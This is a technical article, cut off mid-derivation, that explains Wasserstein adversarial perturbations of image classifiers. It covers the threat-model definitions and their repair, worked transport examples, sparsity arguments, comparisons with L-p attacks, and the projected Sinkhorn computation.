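# Wasserstein adversarial perturbations of images and whether they follow object boundaries

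## Images as pixel mass, and the Wasserstein ball around an image

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. A Wasserstein adversarial attack alters an image by moving brightness between nearby pixels, within a limit that accounts for both how much brightness moves and how far.

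Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, introduced the attack and observed that its changes seemed to follow the content of the picture. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, computed the attack more accurately, found changes to a few scattered pixels instead, and attributed the earlier pattern to an approximation. Most of the experiments on the question date from those two years. Judging them requires knowing which altered images the attacker may use, and the first definition of that set was flawed.

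### Threat models, L-p norms and projected gradient descent

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first ones against spam filters to 2004, and credits two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, with independently finding in 2013 that gradient methods produce them for neural networks. NIST classifies them as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. The attacks below are "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because they want to measure how a model performs in the worst case, and because many published defences have withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

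Any such test needs a rule that says which altered images count, since otherwise the attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog and declare victory. That rule is the threat model. The usual one limits the size of the pixel-by-pixel change. Write a greyscale image $x$ as a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes. The L-p norm of the change is

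$$\|\Delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\Delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The L-p norm of a change to an image is the sum of the absolute pixel changes when $p=1$, their straight-line length when $p=2$, and, as $p$ grows without limit, the largest change to any single pixel (the L-infinity norm). An L-p attack may use any image whose change has a norm of at most some radius $\varepsilon$. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, for example, each pixel may go up or down by up to eight of the 255 steps between black and white.

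The standard way to search that set is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from the original image (or a random point near it) and computes the gradient of the model's loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the correct label. The gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The attacker takes a step that way, and if the step has left the allowed set, replaces the result by the nearest image inside it:

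$$x^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\big(x^{(t)} + \text{step}\big).$$

In the L-infinity version, the step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, while in the L-2 version it follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Projection, the return to the allowed set, is simple arithmetic in both cases. For L-infinity, one resets each pixel that has changed too much to its limit, and for L-2, one shrinks the whole change to length $\varepsilon$. Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, which L-p attacks ensure by clipping values outside that range. In principle, PGD can use any other set in place of the L-p ball, provided one can compute the projection.

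Another perturbation set is useful because an L-p norm ignores how pixels are arranged. Rearranging the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the norm of their difference unchanged. But the disturbances that cameras and scenes produce, such as blur, distortion or a small shift, affect neighbouring pixels together.

### The cost of moving mass

We can treat each pixel's intensity as the amount of material at that point on the grid, from none for a black pixel to one unit for a white pixel. Turning one image into another then means moving material between pixels.

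A transport plan is a table $\Pi$ with a row and a column for every pixel, in which the entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Material that stays where it is appears on the diagonal. A second table, the cost matrix $C$, holds the price of moving one unit from $i$ to $j$. Both Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues set that price to the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two pixels, so that a move to the next pixel along a row costs 1 and a move to a diagonal neighbour costs about 1.41. The Wasserstein distance between images $x$ and $z$, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

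$$W(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j .$$

The first condition requires the mass leaving each pixel, counting any that stays in place, to equal the mass the pixel holds. The second requires the mass arriving at each pixel to equal its mass in the new image. The total cost and the conditions are all linear in the entries of $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve reliably. The difficulty is its size. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784, so a full transport plan between two of them has 614,656 entries. The formula gives the distance of order 1. Higher orders raise each pixel distance to a power, but the main experiments use order 1.

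A row of four pixels is small enough to do by hand. Let the original be $x=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2,\,0)$ and the altered image $z=(0.3,\,0.4,\,0.1,\,0.2)$. Pixel 1 has to lose 0.2 and pixel 3 has to lose 0.1, while pixel 2 gains 0.1 and pixel 4 gains 0.2. One could send the 0.2 from pixel 1 all the way to pixel 4, at a cost of 0.2 × 3, and the 0.1 from pixel 3 back to pixel 2, at a cost of 0.1 × 1. That comes to 0.7. The following plan is cheaper:

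| | to pixel 1 | to pixel 2 | to pixel 3 | to pixel 4 | row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from pixel 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| from pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| from pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| from pixel 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| column total | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Its cost is 0.5, the sum of 0.1 × 1 for the move from pixel 1 to pixel 2, 0.1 × 3 for pixel 1 to pixel 4, and 0.1 × 1 for pixel 3 to pixel 4.

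No plan does better, which is quick to check on a single row of pixels. In that case, the distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two images' running totals, a fact used in *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019). The running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1 for $x$ and 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 1 for $z$. The differences, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, are the net amounts of mass that any plan must move across the three gaps between neighbouring pixels. Moving one unit of mass across one gap adds 1 to the total, so the distance is 0.5. On a two-dimensional grid, mass can take many routes between two pixels, so this shortcut fails and one has to solve a linear program.

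The same row shows that L-p norms ignore where the changes occur. The changes from $x$ to $z$ are −0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.2. Swapping the two increases gives pixel 2 a gain of 0.2 and pixel 4 a gain of 0.1. The sizes of the changes stay the same, so every L-p norm does too. The Wasserstein distance falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because all the mass pixel 1 loses can now move to the pixel next to it.

Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a six-pixel image. Shifting it one pixel to the right changes some pixels by the maximum possible amount, so the L-infinity distance is as large as it can be, even though no mass moves more than one pixel. Making every pixel slightly greyer changes no pixel much, but requires moving mass across half the image. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a similar difference between metrics when they shifted MNIST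 images by 5, 10 and 20% of their width. The average Wasserstein distance from the original grew roughly in proportion to the shift, from 1.0 to 2.2 to 4.2. The L-2 distance began to level off, going from 5.2 to 8.1 to 10.3, presumably because moving a digit further adds little to the L-2 distance once it no longer overlaps its old position.

### Repairing the first definition

Wong and colleagues define the Wasserstein ball around an image as the set of all images within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of it. They define this distance for images whose pixels add up to 1. Real images don't, so one first divides every pixel by the image's total. This step is a flaw in the definition because it removes overall brightness, making an image and a dimmed copy of it identical.

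Hu and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier that Wong and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. They divided the pixel values of every test image by 30, and the classifier misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. The Wasserstein distance between each dimmed image and its original was exactly zero, so the dimmed image lay inside a Wasserstein ball of any radius around the original.

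The 86% reflects a flaw in the definition as written, under which the classifier's accuracy could be no higher than 14% at any radius. The hardened classifier did not fail against the kind of attack it was trained on. Hu and colleagues note that the 2019 algorithm rescales each altered image to the original's total brightness, so equal brightness was already an unstated assumption. The attack is also easy for a human viewer to notice, because a white pixel divided by 30 has a value of about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which looks black on most screens.

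The repair writes the assumption down and adds a second one. With $m$ for the total mass of the original image, the ball becomes

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon)=\Big\{\,z:\ W\!\big(\tfrac{x}{m},\tfrac{z}{m}\big)\le\varepsilon,\quad \sum_i z_i=\sum_i x_i=m,\quad 0\le z_i\le 1\,\Big\}.$$

The middle condition, conservation of mass, lets the attacker rearrange brightness but not create or destroy it, which rules out the dimming attack. Unbalanced transport relaxes this condition by letting mass appear or vanish with a penalty. The last condition keeps every pixel within the range that an image file can hold. A plan that moves mass from several bright pixels onto one can easily push that pixel above the maximum, and clipping the excess would destroy mass, so an attack has to keep pixels in range some other way.

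Wu and colleagues define the distance only between images of equal mass, without normalising them, and set the budget at $\varepsilon$ times the mass of the original. Scaling both images by the same factor scales the transport cost of every plan by that factor, so for a greyscale image the two definitions allow exactly the same altered images.

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, and all of these attacks let mass move only within its own channel, which keeps the problem two-dimensional. Hu and colleagues state conservation of mass for the image as a whole but normalise each channel separately. Taken literally, this would let an attacker dim the red channel and brighten the green one by the same total, at distance zero. But the rule that mass stays in its channel implies the stricter reading, in which each channel keeps its own total.

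### What a radius means

A radius of 0.1 allows the attacker to move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% of it by two pixels, or any mixture with the same total. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel has a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, ten times that radius, as long as nothing bright falls off the edge. Every unit of mass moves one pixel, and no plan can shift the centre of mass that far with less movement. Wong and colleagues report their main result at a radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the radius grow to 2 on MNIST. Wu and colleagues use radii between 0.001 and 0.005 on CIFAR-10, where the attacker can move at most 0.5% of the mass by one pixel.

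Even these small budgets allow large changes to single pixels, because they limit only the total change over the image. Suppose a digit holds as much mass as a hundred white pixels. Moving all the mass from one white pixel into a black neighbour shifts a hundredth of the total by one step, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01. Both pixels change by the full range of the scale, which is the largest possible L-infinity change.

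To keep the computation manageable, Wong and colleagues let mass travel only within a 5 by 5 window centred on the pixel it starts from, and Wu and colleagues do the same. A pixel then has 25 possible destinations, counting itself, instead of 784. A plan confined to these windows is still a transport plan, so if its cost is within the budget, the true distance is too, and the image is legal. But the restriction can also exclude legal images. As Hu and colleagues point out, a 5 by 5 window does not allow the whole picture to shift by more than two pixels, which rules out some of the everyday distortions that motivated the distance.

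Wong and colleagues tried several window sizes on MNIST, measuring adversarial accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. With 3 by 3 windows and a radius of 1.83, the attack reduced an ordinary model's adversarial accuracy to 2.8%, but a model built to be provably robust to L-infinity changes still had 41%. The larger windows performed about alike. Limiting the attack to 5 by 5 windows therefore seems to weaken it little, at least on MNIST digits with the 2019 method.

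Comparing radii between papers takes some conversion, since the same symbol $\varepsilon$ stands for different things.

| Work | Treatment of mass | Radius as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | image scaled to a total of 1 | fraction of mass × pixels moved |
| Levine and Feizi | image scaled to a total of 1 | the same, after a correction for a different pixel distance |
| Hu and colleagues | each colour channel scaled to a total of 1, and the distances added | often multiplied by the number of pixels in the image |
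| Wu and colleagues | no scaling, with a budget proportional to total mass | fraction of mass × pixels moved |

Multiplying by the pixel count causes the largest apparent mismatch. An entry of 100 for MNIST in Hu and colleagues' results means 100/784, or about 0.13, while Wong and colleagues' radius of 0.5 would be 392 on that scale. Summing over channels matters only for colour images. If red, green and blue are equally bright, Wu and colleagues' radius limits the average of the three channel distances and Hu and colleagues' radius limits their sum, so the same set of images has a radius three times as large in Hu and colleagues' convention.

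Levine and Feizi, who work on defences, use the city-block distance between pixels, which adds the horizontal and vertical steps. A diagonal move of one pixel each way then has a length of 2, instead of the straight-line distance of 1.41. The two measures never differ by more than a factor of √2, and Levine and Feizi divide their radii by that factor before reporting them, so their figures can safely be compared with those of Wong and colleagues.

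### Wasserstein balls around a whole dataset

The phrase "Wasserstein ball" has an older use in machine learning, where the centre of the ball is a whole distribution of data, for instance a training set in which each of $N$ images carries a weight of $1/N$. These weights are the mass, and a transport plan moves them between complete images instead of moving brightness between pixels. The transport cost is typically an L-p norm of the difference between the two images. In this approach, called distributionally robust optimisation, one trains a model to do well on every distribution in the ball, or against an imaginary adversary that is penalised for moving away from the centre. Wong and colleagues distinguish their work from this older use, naming a 2018 method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi.

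*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the usual reason for using a Wasserstein ball around a data distribution, which is that a model fitted to a finite sample may do badly when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. Such a ball can also be used to test a model, because it lets an attacker divide one perturbation budget among many images. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) found that one CIFAR-10 network kept 58.5% accuracy under their search at 8/255 when they used a Wasserstein distance of infinite order, which limits the change to each image separately, as an ordinary L-p attack does. Order 2 limits only an average over the images, so the attacker can make larger changes where they cause more errors, and accuracy fell to 25.2%. With order 1 it fell to 12.9%. For training, *Brenier Meets Adversarial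 Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) compared a new distributional method with standard adversarial training, which perturbs each image separately. On CIFAR-10, the new method kept 57.7% accuracy under a strong L-2 attack, against 50.3% for standard adversarial training, and scored 82.8% against 79.9% on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. On CIFAR-10.1, a freshly collected test set and so the closest of these tests to a natural change in the data, it scored 82.6% against 80.3%, but a network trained with no adversary scored 87.1%.

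## Which image features Wasserstein and L-p perturbations change

In the six-pixel example of Wong and colleagues, a shift is small in Wasserstein distance and large in L-infinity, and greying is the reverse. We can add numbers to this contrast using the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Shifting it one pixel to the right gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The largest pixel change is 1, the maximum possible, and the Wasserstein distance is also 1, since all the mass moves one pixel. Greying the row by a tenth gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), an L-infinity change of only 0.1. A tenth of the mass has to move three pixels, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3. This is still less than for the shift, but per unit of L-infinity change, the Wasserstein distance is three times as large for greying as for shifting. Greying the row completely, to 0.5 everywhere, gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.5.

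Hu and colleagues measured the same two kinds of distance for everyday changes to real images, averaged over each test set. Besides the shifts, they rotated and blurred the images:

| Change | MNIST, L-2 | MNIST, Wasserstein | CIFAR-10, L-2 | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotation by 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| rotation by 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| rotation by 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
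| blur 3 pixels wide | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| blur 5 pixels wide | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| blur 7 pixels wide | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

The L-2 distances for the two datasets are on different scales. Two 32 by 32 colour images with values between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 55.4 in L-2, and the 20° rotation exceeds that, so the CIFAR-10 pixels must have been on another scale. Distances within CIFAR-10 can still be compared. Rotating a photograph by 10° and blurring it over five pixels produce the same Wasserstein distance, 1.6, but the rotation is more than twice as large in L-2. A blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which are mostly similar in a photograph, while a rotation moves whole edges across the pixel grid.

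These distances are large compared with the radii that attackers use on photographs. The smallest Wasserstein distance for CIFAR-10 is 0.8, while Wong and colleagues' main result uses a radius of 0.1. Even if the 0.8 is a sum over three colour channels, the average per channel is still well over 0.1, and more than fifty times the largest radius that Wu and colleagues use. An attack within these radii therefore can't visibly rotate or blur the whole photograph, which may be part of why hardening classifiers against such attacks rarely helped with rotation or blur. On MNIST, where radii reach 0.5 and higher, the lightest blur and the 5° rotation are within the attacker's range.

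### The best change when the loss is linear

The budget fixes which images the attacker may use, but the best of them depends on the gradient. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel $i$. For a small change $\Delta$, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i\Delta_i$. If that formula were exact, a single PGD step of size $\varepsilon$ would be the best change under an L-infinity budget (left) or an L-2 budget (right):

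$$\Delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\|g\|_2}.$$

With an L-1 budget, the attacker spends everything on the pixel with the steepest gradient, as far as the pixel range allows.

A Wasserstein attacker can't brighten a pixel without darkening another. Moving one unit of mass from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ raises the loss by $g_j-g_i$ and uses up $C_{ij}$ of the budget, so the value of the move per unit of budget is

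$$\frac{g_j-g_i}{C_{ij}}.$$

The attacker makes the move with the highest ratio first, and goes on to the next when the source pixel runs out of mass. (If a pixel has two good destinations at different distances, the attacker also has to weigh the extra gain from the farther one against its extra cost.)

Suppose a row of four equally grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has gradient (−1, 2, 0.2, 0.5). Moving mass from pixel 1 to pixel 2 raises the attacker's objective by 3 per unit of budget. The next best moves are from pixel 3 to pixel 2, which raises it by 1.8, and from pixel 4 to pixel 2, which raises it by only 0.75 because the distance is 2. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker makes only the first move.

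| Budget of 0.3 in | Best change | New image | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 1.11 |
| L-2 | (−0.13, +0.26, +0.03, +0.07) | (0.37, 0.76, 0.53, 0.57) | 0.69 |
| L-1 | (0, +0.3, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 |
| mass × distance | (−0.3, +0.3, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 |

The last column can't be used to rank the attacks, since 0.3 measures a different quantity in each row of the table. The row of pixels holds 2 units of mass, so the Wasserstein attacker's budget corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of 0.15. The attacks differ in which pixels they change. Pixels 3 and 4 have positive gradients, so the L-infinity and L-2 attackers brighten both, while the Wasserstein attacker changes neither.

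Adding 1 to every entry of the gradient would change the L-infinity and L-2 results but not the Wasserstein one, which depends only on differences in the gradient between pixels. A Wasserstein attacker therefore gains little where the gradient is large but uniform, and much more where it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. These places need not lie on object edges, because the gradient depends on the classifier as well as the image and can change sharply even in a smooth patch of sky.

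### Why the exact solution is sparse for a linear loss

If we raise the budget in the example to 0.7 and ignore, for now, the rule that no pixel may exceed 1, all of pixel 1's mass moves to pixel 2, which uses 0.5 of the budget. The remaining 0.2 is enough to move 0.2 of mass from pixel 3 to pixel 2, leaving 0.3 at pixel 3. Every other pixel's mass either stays where it is or moves entirely to one place.

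This holds for images of any size. With a linear loss, the attacker's problem is the linear program

$$\max_{\Pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,g_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta ,$$

where $\delta$ is the budget in units of mass times distance. Wu and colleagues solve a problem of this form at each step of one of their attacks. The columns need no condition of their own, since the new image is simply whatever mass arrives. That leaves one condition for each of the $n$ pixels, plus the budget. A linear program like this one always has an optimal solution at a corner of the allowed set, and a corner solution has at most as many non-zero entries as there are conditions, here $n+1$. Each pixel that holds mass needs at least one non-zero entry in its row, because its mass has to go somewhere. At most one entry is left over,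 so at most one pixel can divide its mass between two places. (Black pixels have empty rows, and dropping them removes as many conditions as rows.)

The single exception, a pixel whose mass is split, is sometimes unavoidable. In a two-pixel example from Wu and colleagues, a white pixel sits next to a black one and the budget allows half a unit of mass to move. The only optimal plan moves half of the white pixel's mass and leaves the rest.

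At realistic radii, the corner solution changes very few values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, one for each colour at each pixel. At a radius of 0.005, at most 0.5% of the mass can move. If the source pixels have average brightness, the corner solution empties about 15 values and adds to at most as many others. Dark pixels have less mass to move, so the attacker could empty more of them.

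Keeping pixels within the valid range complicates this. When Wu and colleagues ran their exact attack on 100 MNIST digits at a radius of 0.5 without enforcing the range, the brightest pixel reached 4.1, where 1 is white. In the worst case, 15.8% of an image's mass lay above the limit. Enforcing the range adds a condition for every pixel, and each pixel that fills up allows one more pixel to split its mass. In the four-pixel row with a budget of 0.7, the mass from pixel 1 fills pixel 2. The attacker then does best by using the remaining 0.2 to move mass from pixel 3 to pixel 4, which gains only 0.3 per unit.

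A neural network's loss isn't linear, however, so the best plan may not be at a corner. Suppose the gradient at pixel 1 rose from −1 to 0.2 as the pixel lost its first 0.1 of mass, and kept rising after that. Pixel 3 would then become the better source, so the attacker would split the mass of both pixels, moving part of it and leaving the rest.

The algorithms can spread changes too. Frank-Wolfe, the method in which Wu and colleagues solve the linear program, moves only part of the way to each solution and then computes a new gradient. The final plan is a weighted average of many plans, so if each empties a different handful of pixels, the average can change hundreds. Projected gradient descent does not solve the linear program. The corner argument therefore gives reason to expect sparse perturbations at small budgets, like those Wu and colleagues found, but does not prove that an attack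 will produce them.

### Measured sparsity of L-p attacks

Two 2026 studies measured how concentrated the changes from L-p attacks are. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied $p$ from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four image datasets. To make the attacks equally effective, they set the budget for each norm so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They measured sparsity by how unequally the change is spread over the pixels, and smoothness mainly by how little blurring changes the perturbation.

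Smoothness rose with $p$ and levelled off near $p=1.4$. Sparsity generally fell as $p$ grew, but it peaked near $p=1.3$, although the corner argument for an L-1 budget implies a peak at $p=1$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to their switch from one algorithm at exactly $p=1$ to a version of Frank-Wolfe from 1.01 upwards. The changes made by the $p=1$ algorithm also looked more concentrated on the main object than those made by Frank-Wolfe at almost the same norm, so the choice of algorithm can affect whether a perturbation seems to follow an object. The difference between the algorithms largely vanished on adversarially trained networks, where attacks with $p$ near 1 had to change a large share of the image.

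A perturbation may also be more concentrated than the attack requires. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L-1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. Like a Wasserstein budget, an L-1 budget limits a total over the image but allows large changes to single pixels. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, attacks with a cap of 32/255 or tighter kept a median of 97% of their original success. The largest change in a perturbation fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values, $\|\Delta\|_1^2/\|\Delta\|_2^2$, nearly tripled.

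The attack has to apply the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations, the success rate of one attack on CIFAR-10 dropped to 3.8%, compared with 91.9% when the search obeyed the same cap. Ordinary classifiers therefore usually have widely spread weaknesses as well as concentrated ones, and a plain L-1 attack finds the concentrated ones because its budget makes concentrated changes easier. Results for hardened classifiers varied more. On two networks trained against L-infinity attacks, one of the L-1 attacks kept 95% of its success only when there was no cap. Shirian and colleagues didn't test Wasserstein attacks, but their result is a reason not to assume that a sparse perturbation shows which pixels matter for the classification.

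### Fine patterns are cheap and broad ones dear

L-p norms measure a fine texture and a broad change in lighting as equally large if the pixel changes are the same size, whereas Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the pixel mass moves. For example, there are two ways to change every pixel of an evenly grey 32×32 image by the same amount $a$. In a checkerboard, every other pixel loses $a$ and its neighbour gains it, so the mass moves 1 pixel. In a left-right shift of brightness, every pixel in the left half loses $a$ and every pixel in the right half gains it. The same amount of mass moves, but it travels 16 pixels on average, so the checkerboard's Wasserstein distance from the original image is one sixteenth as large.

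When vertical stripes alternately lose and gain $a$, starting from the edge of the image, the Wasserstein distance is exactly proportional to the stripe width. It is the same for one-pixel stripes as for the checkerboard, and four times as large for four-pixel stripes. Two 16-pixel stripes are the left-right shift. No Wasserstein perturbation, however large, can brighten the whole image, because that would create mass.

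If the grey is halfway between black and white, a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 allows a checkerboard with an amplitude of 0.1, about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white, but a left-right shift of fewer than two steps. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows eight steps for both. The 5 by 5 windows that Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues impose don't rule out the left-right shift, because each pixel in a grey image can pass mass to the next, and many short moves in a line add up to the same Wasserstein distance as one long move.

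Whether an attack uses fine patterns also depends on what fools the model. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested this on models that take both images and text, using L-infinity attacks at 8/255. It reports that attacks confined to broad patterns and attacks confined to fine ones were both highly effective on 400 samples. If image classifiers behave similarly, a Wasserstein attacker gives up some effective broad changes because they require a larger Wasserstein distance.

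Fine texture alone doesn't show that a perturbation came from a Wasserstein budget. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compares ordinary gradient attacks on pixels with an attack that alters an image's compressed representation in a generative model. Across 100 images, the pixel attacks produced diffuse, texture-like changes with more of their energy in fine detail, even though their budgets did not favor fine detail. The attack on the compressed representation produced smoother changes concentrated on the object.

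Fine patterns add little to the Wasserstein distance, which also weakens the original case for using it. Shifts, rotations and lens distortions move neighbouring pixels in nearly the same direction, as Hu and colleagues point out, but a Wasserstein ball also contains rearrangements in which neighbours move in unrelated directions, as long as the total movement is small. They suggest either limiting how much the movements in a transport plan may vary or filtering fine detail out of the gradient before each step. The first option makes the set of allowed plans non-convex and so hard to search, and they left both for later work.

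### Black backgrounds and photographs

MNIST digits are white strokes on black. Black pixels have no mass, so they can only brighten if mass moves to them from the strokes. When mass can only move within 5 by 5 windows, background pixels more than two rows or columns from any stroke cannot change. Mass cannot be relayed through the black pixels in between, because they start with none. Without the windows, a pixel ten steps from the stroke could brighten, but this would add ten times as much to the Wasserstein distance as brightening a pixel right beside the stroke by the same amount.

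An L-infinity attacker has no such limit and can brighten any background pixel by the full radius. Wong and colleagues show the two attacks side by side on a digit, with a Wasserstein radius of 0.4 and an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The Wasserstein changes resemble the digit's structure, while the L-infinity changes also cover the background. Much of that contrast follows from the budget, because a Wasserstein perturbation on a black background has to stay close to the strokes no matter how it is computed. A picture of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the attack picks out shapes.

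A Wasserstein perturbation would change much the same parts of the image if the digit were black on white. White pixels can't become brighter, so any mass they lose has to move to pixels with room for it, which are in or near the stroke. The main difference is the size of the budget, which is proportional to the image's total mass. In a 784-pixel image, inverting a digit with the mass of 100 white pixels gives a mass of 684, so the same radius allows nearly seven times as much movement. An L-p budget is the same whether the digit or the background is white.

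In most photographs, the background is neither black nor white, though night skies and overexposed windows are exceptions. Pixels in a wall or a blue sky can both lose and gain mass, so a Wasserstein attacker can draw a fine pattern there for the same Wasserstein distance as on the object. If perturbations of ordinary photographs do follow objects, there must be another cause.

L-p attacks differ in how much background they change. Wu and colleagues observe that both L-infinity and L-2 examples tend to disturb the background, while Wasserstein examples redistribute mass. However, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, notes that L-2 changes can appear to concentrate on the salient parts of an image. Both observations are compatible with the linear calculation, in which the L-infinity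 change is equally strong everywhere and the L-2 change is large wherever the gradient is large. Depending on the classifier and image, that may be on the object or the background.

### Comparing how visible the changes are

A Wasserstein radius and an L-p radius have different units, so comparing the attacks fairly requires a third measure, ideally of how much a person would notice. One candidate is LPIPS, which runs two images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?* (Bezirganyan, 2023) tests whether adversarial examples distort LPIPS in addition to fooling the classifier.

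Bezirganyan attacked a VGG-16 classifier on photographs in ten classes, using L-infinity PGD and the Wasserstein attacks of Wu et al. and Hu et al., with budgets at which about 99% of the attacks succeeded. The control images had perturbations made for other images, which look similar but rarely fool the classifier. Only 7% of the L-infinity controls fooled it. Bezirganyan reasons that if LPIPS measured only visible change, adversarial images and controls should get similar scores.

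For the L-infinity attack, the two sets of scores nearly matched when LPIPS ran on a different network from the one under attack. The gap, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, was less than 0.01 with either of two other networks, compared with 0.18 with VGG-16, the network under attack. For the Wasserstein attacks, the gap on the other two networks ranged from 0.16 to 0.51. Bezirganyan concluded that Wasserstein attacks also fool LPIPS, so LPIPS can't be used to compare them with L-p attacks, and comparisons still require surveys of human viewers.

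The control is less convincing for Wasserstein attacks than for L-infinity ones. L-infinity noise has about the same size on any image, but a Wasserstein perturbation depends on its image because it darkens only pixels that had enough brightness to lose. When it is transplanted to another image, some of those pixels will be too dark to lose that much, and clipping them changes the total brightness. Bezirganyan acknowledges in a note that a transplanted perturbation may be easier to see, so some of the gap could come from controls that really do look different. At a very small radius, 0.0005, images from Hu and colleagues' attack scored as closer to their originals than the controls did. A fooled metric and a more visible control would explain this result equally well.

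## Computing the attack: approximate projection, exact projection and Frank-Wolfe

Projection onto a Wasserstein ball has no simple formula, unlike projection onto an L-p ball. Even checking whether an image lies inside the ball requires solving a large linear program, as Wu (2020) notes in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, a master's thesis that extends the paper by Wu and colleagues.

Write $x$ for the original image, scaled to a total mass of 1, and $w$ for the image after the gradient step, on the same scale. The projection is the image $z$ that solves

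$$\min_{z,\ \Pi\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\varepsilon .$$

The objective involves only the pixels of $z$, but the conditions involve the whole transport plan, which has a variable for every pair of pixels (614,656 for an MNIST digit). A 224 by 224 colour photograph from the ImageNet collection needs about 7.5 billion variables, even though mass must stay in its own colour channel. According to Wu, storing such a plan takes 28.1 gigabytes of memory. Standard software can solve the smaller problem once, but an attack needs a projection after every step, and Wong and colleagues allow up to 200 steps for a digit and 400 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

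### Projected Sinkhorn

The 2019 solution was to change the objective slightly, so that it has an easier answer:

$$\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\gamma\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}.$$

The added sum is lowest when the plan spreads mass evenly, so this is entropic regularisation with weight $\gamma$. Wong and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1/1000 for MNIST and 1/3000 for CIFAR-10. They adapted the idea from Cuturi, who in 2013 added the same term to the Wasserstein distance and computed the result with the Sinkhorn algorithm. This algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table until both have the right totals.

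The regularised problem is easier because one can solve it through its dual variables, which act as prices on the conditions. There are three kinds. Each pixel of the original image has an $\alpha_i$, for the condition on its row total. Each pixel of the new image has a $\beta_j$, for its column total. A single number $\psi\ge 0$ is the price of transport. At the optimum, these prices determine everything else:

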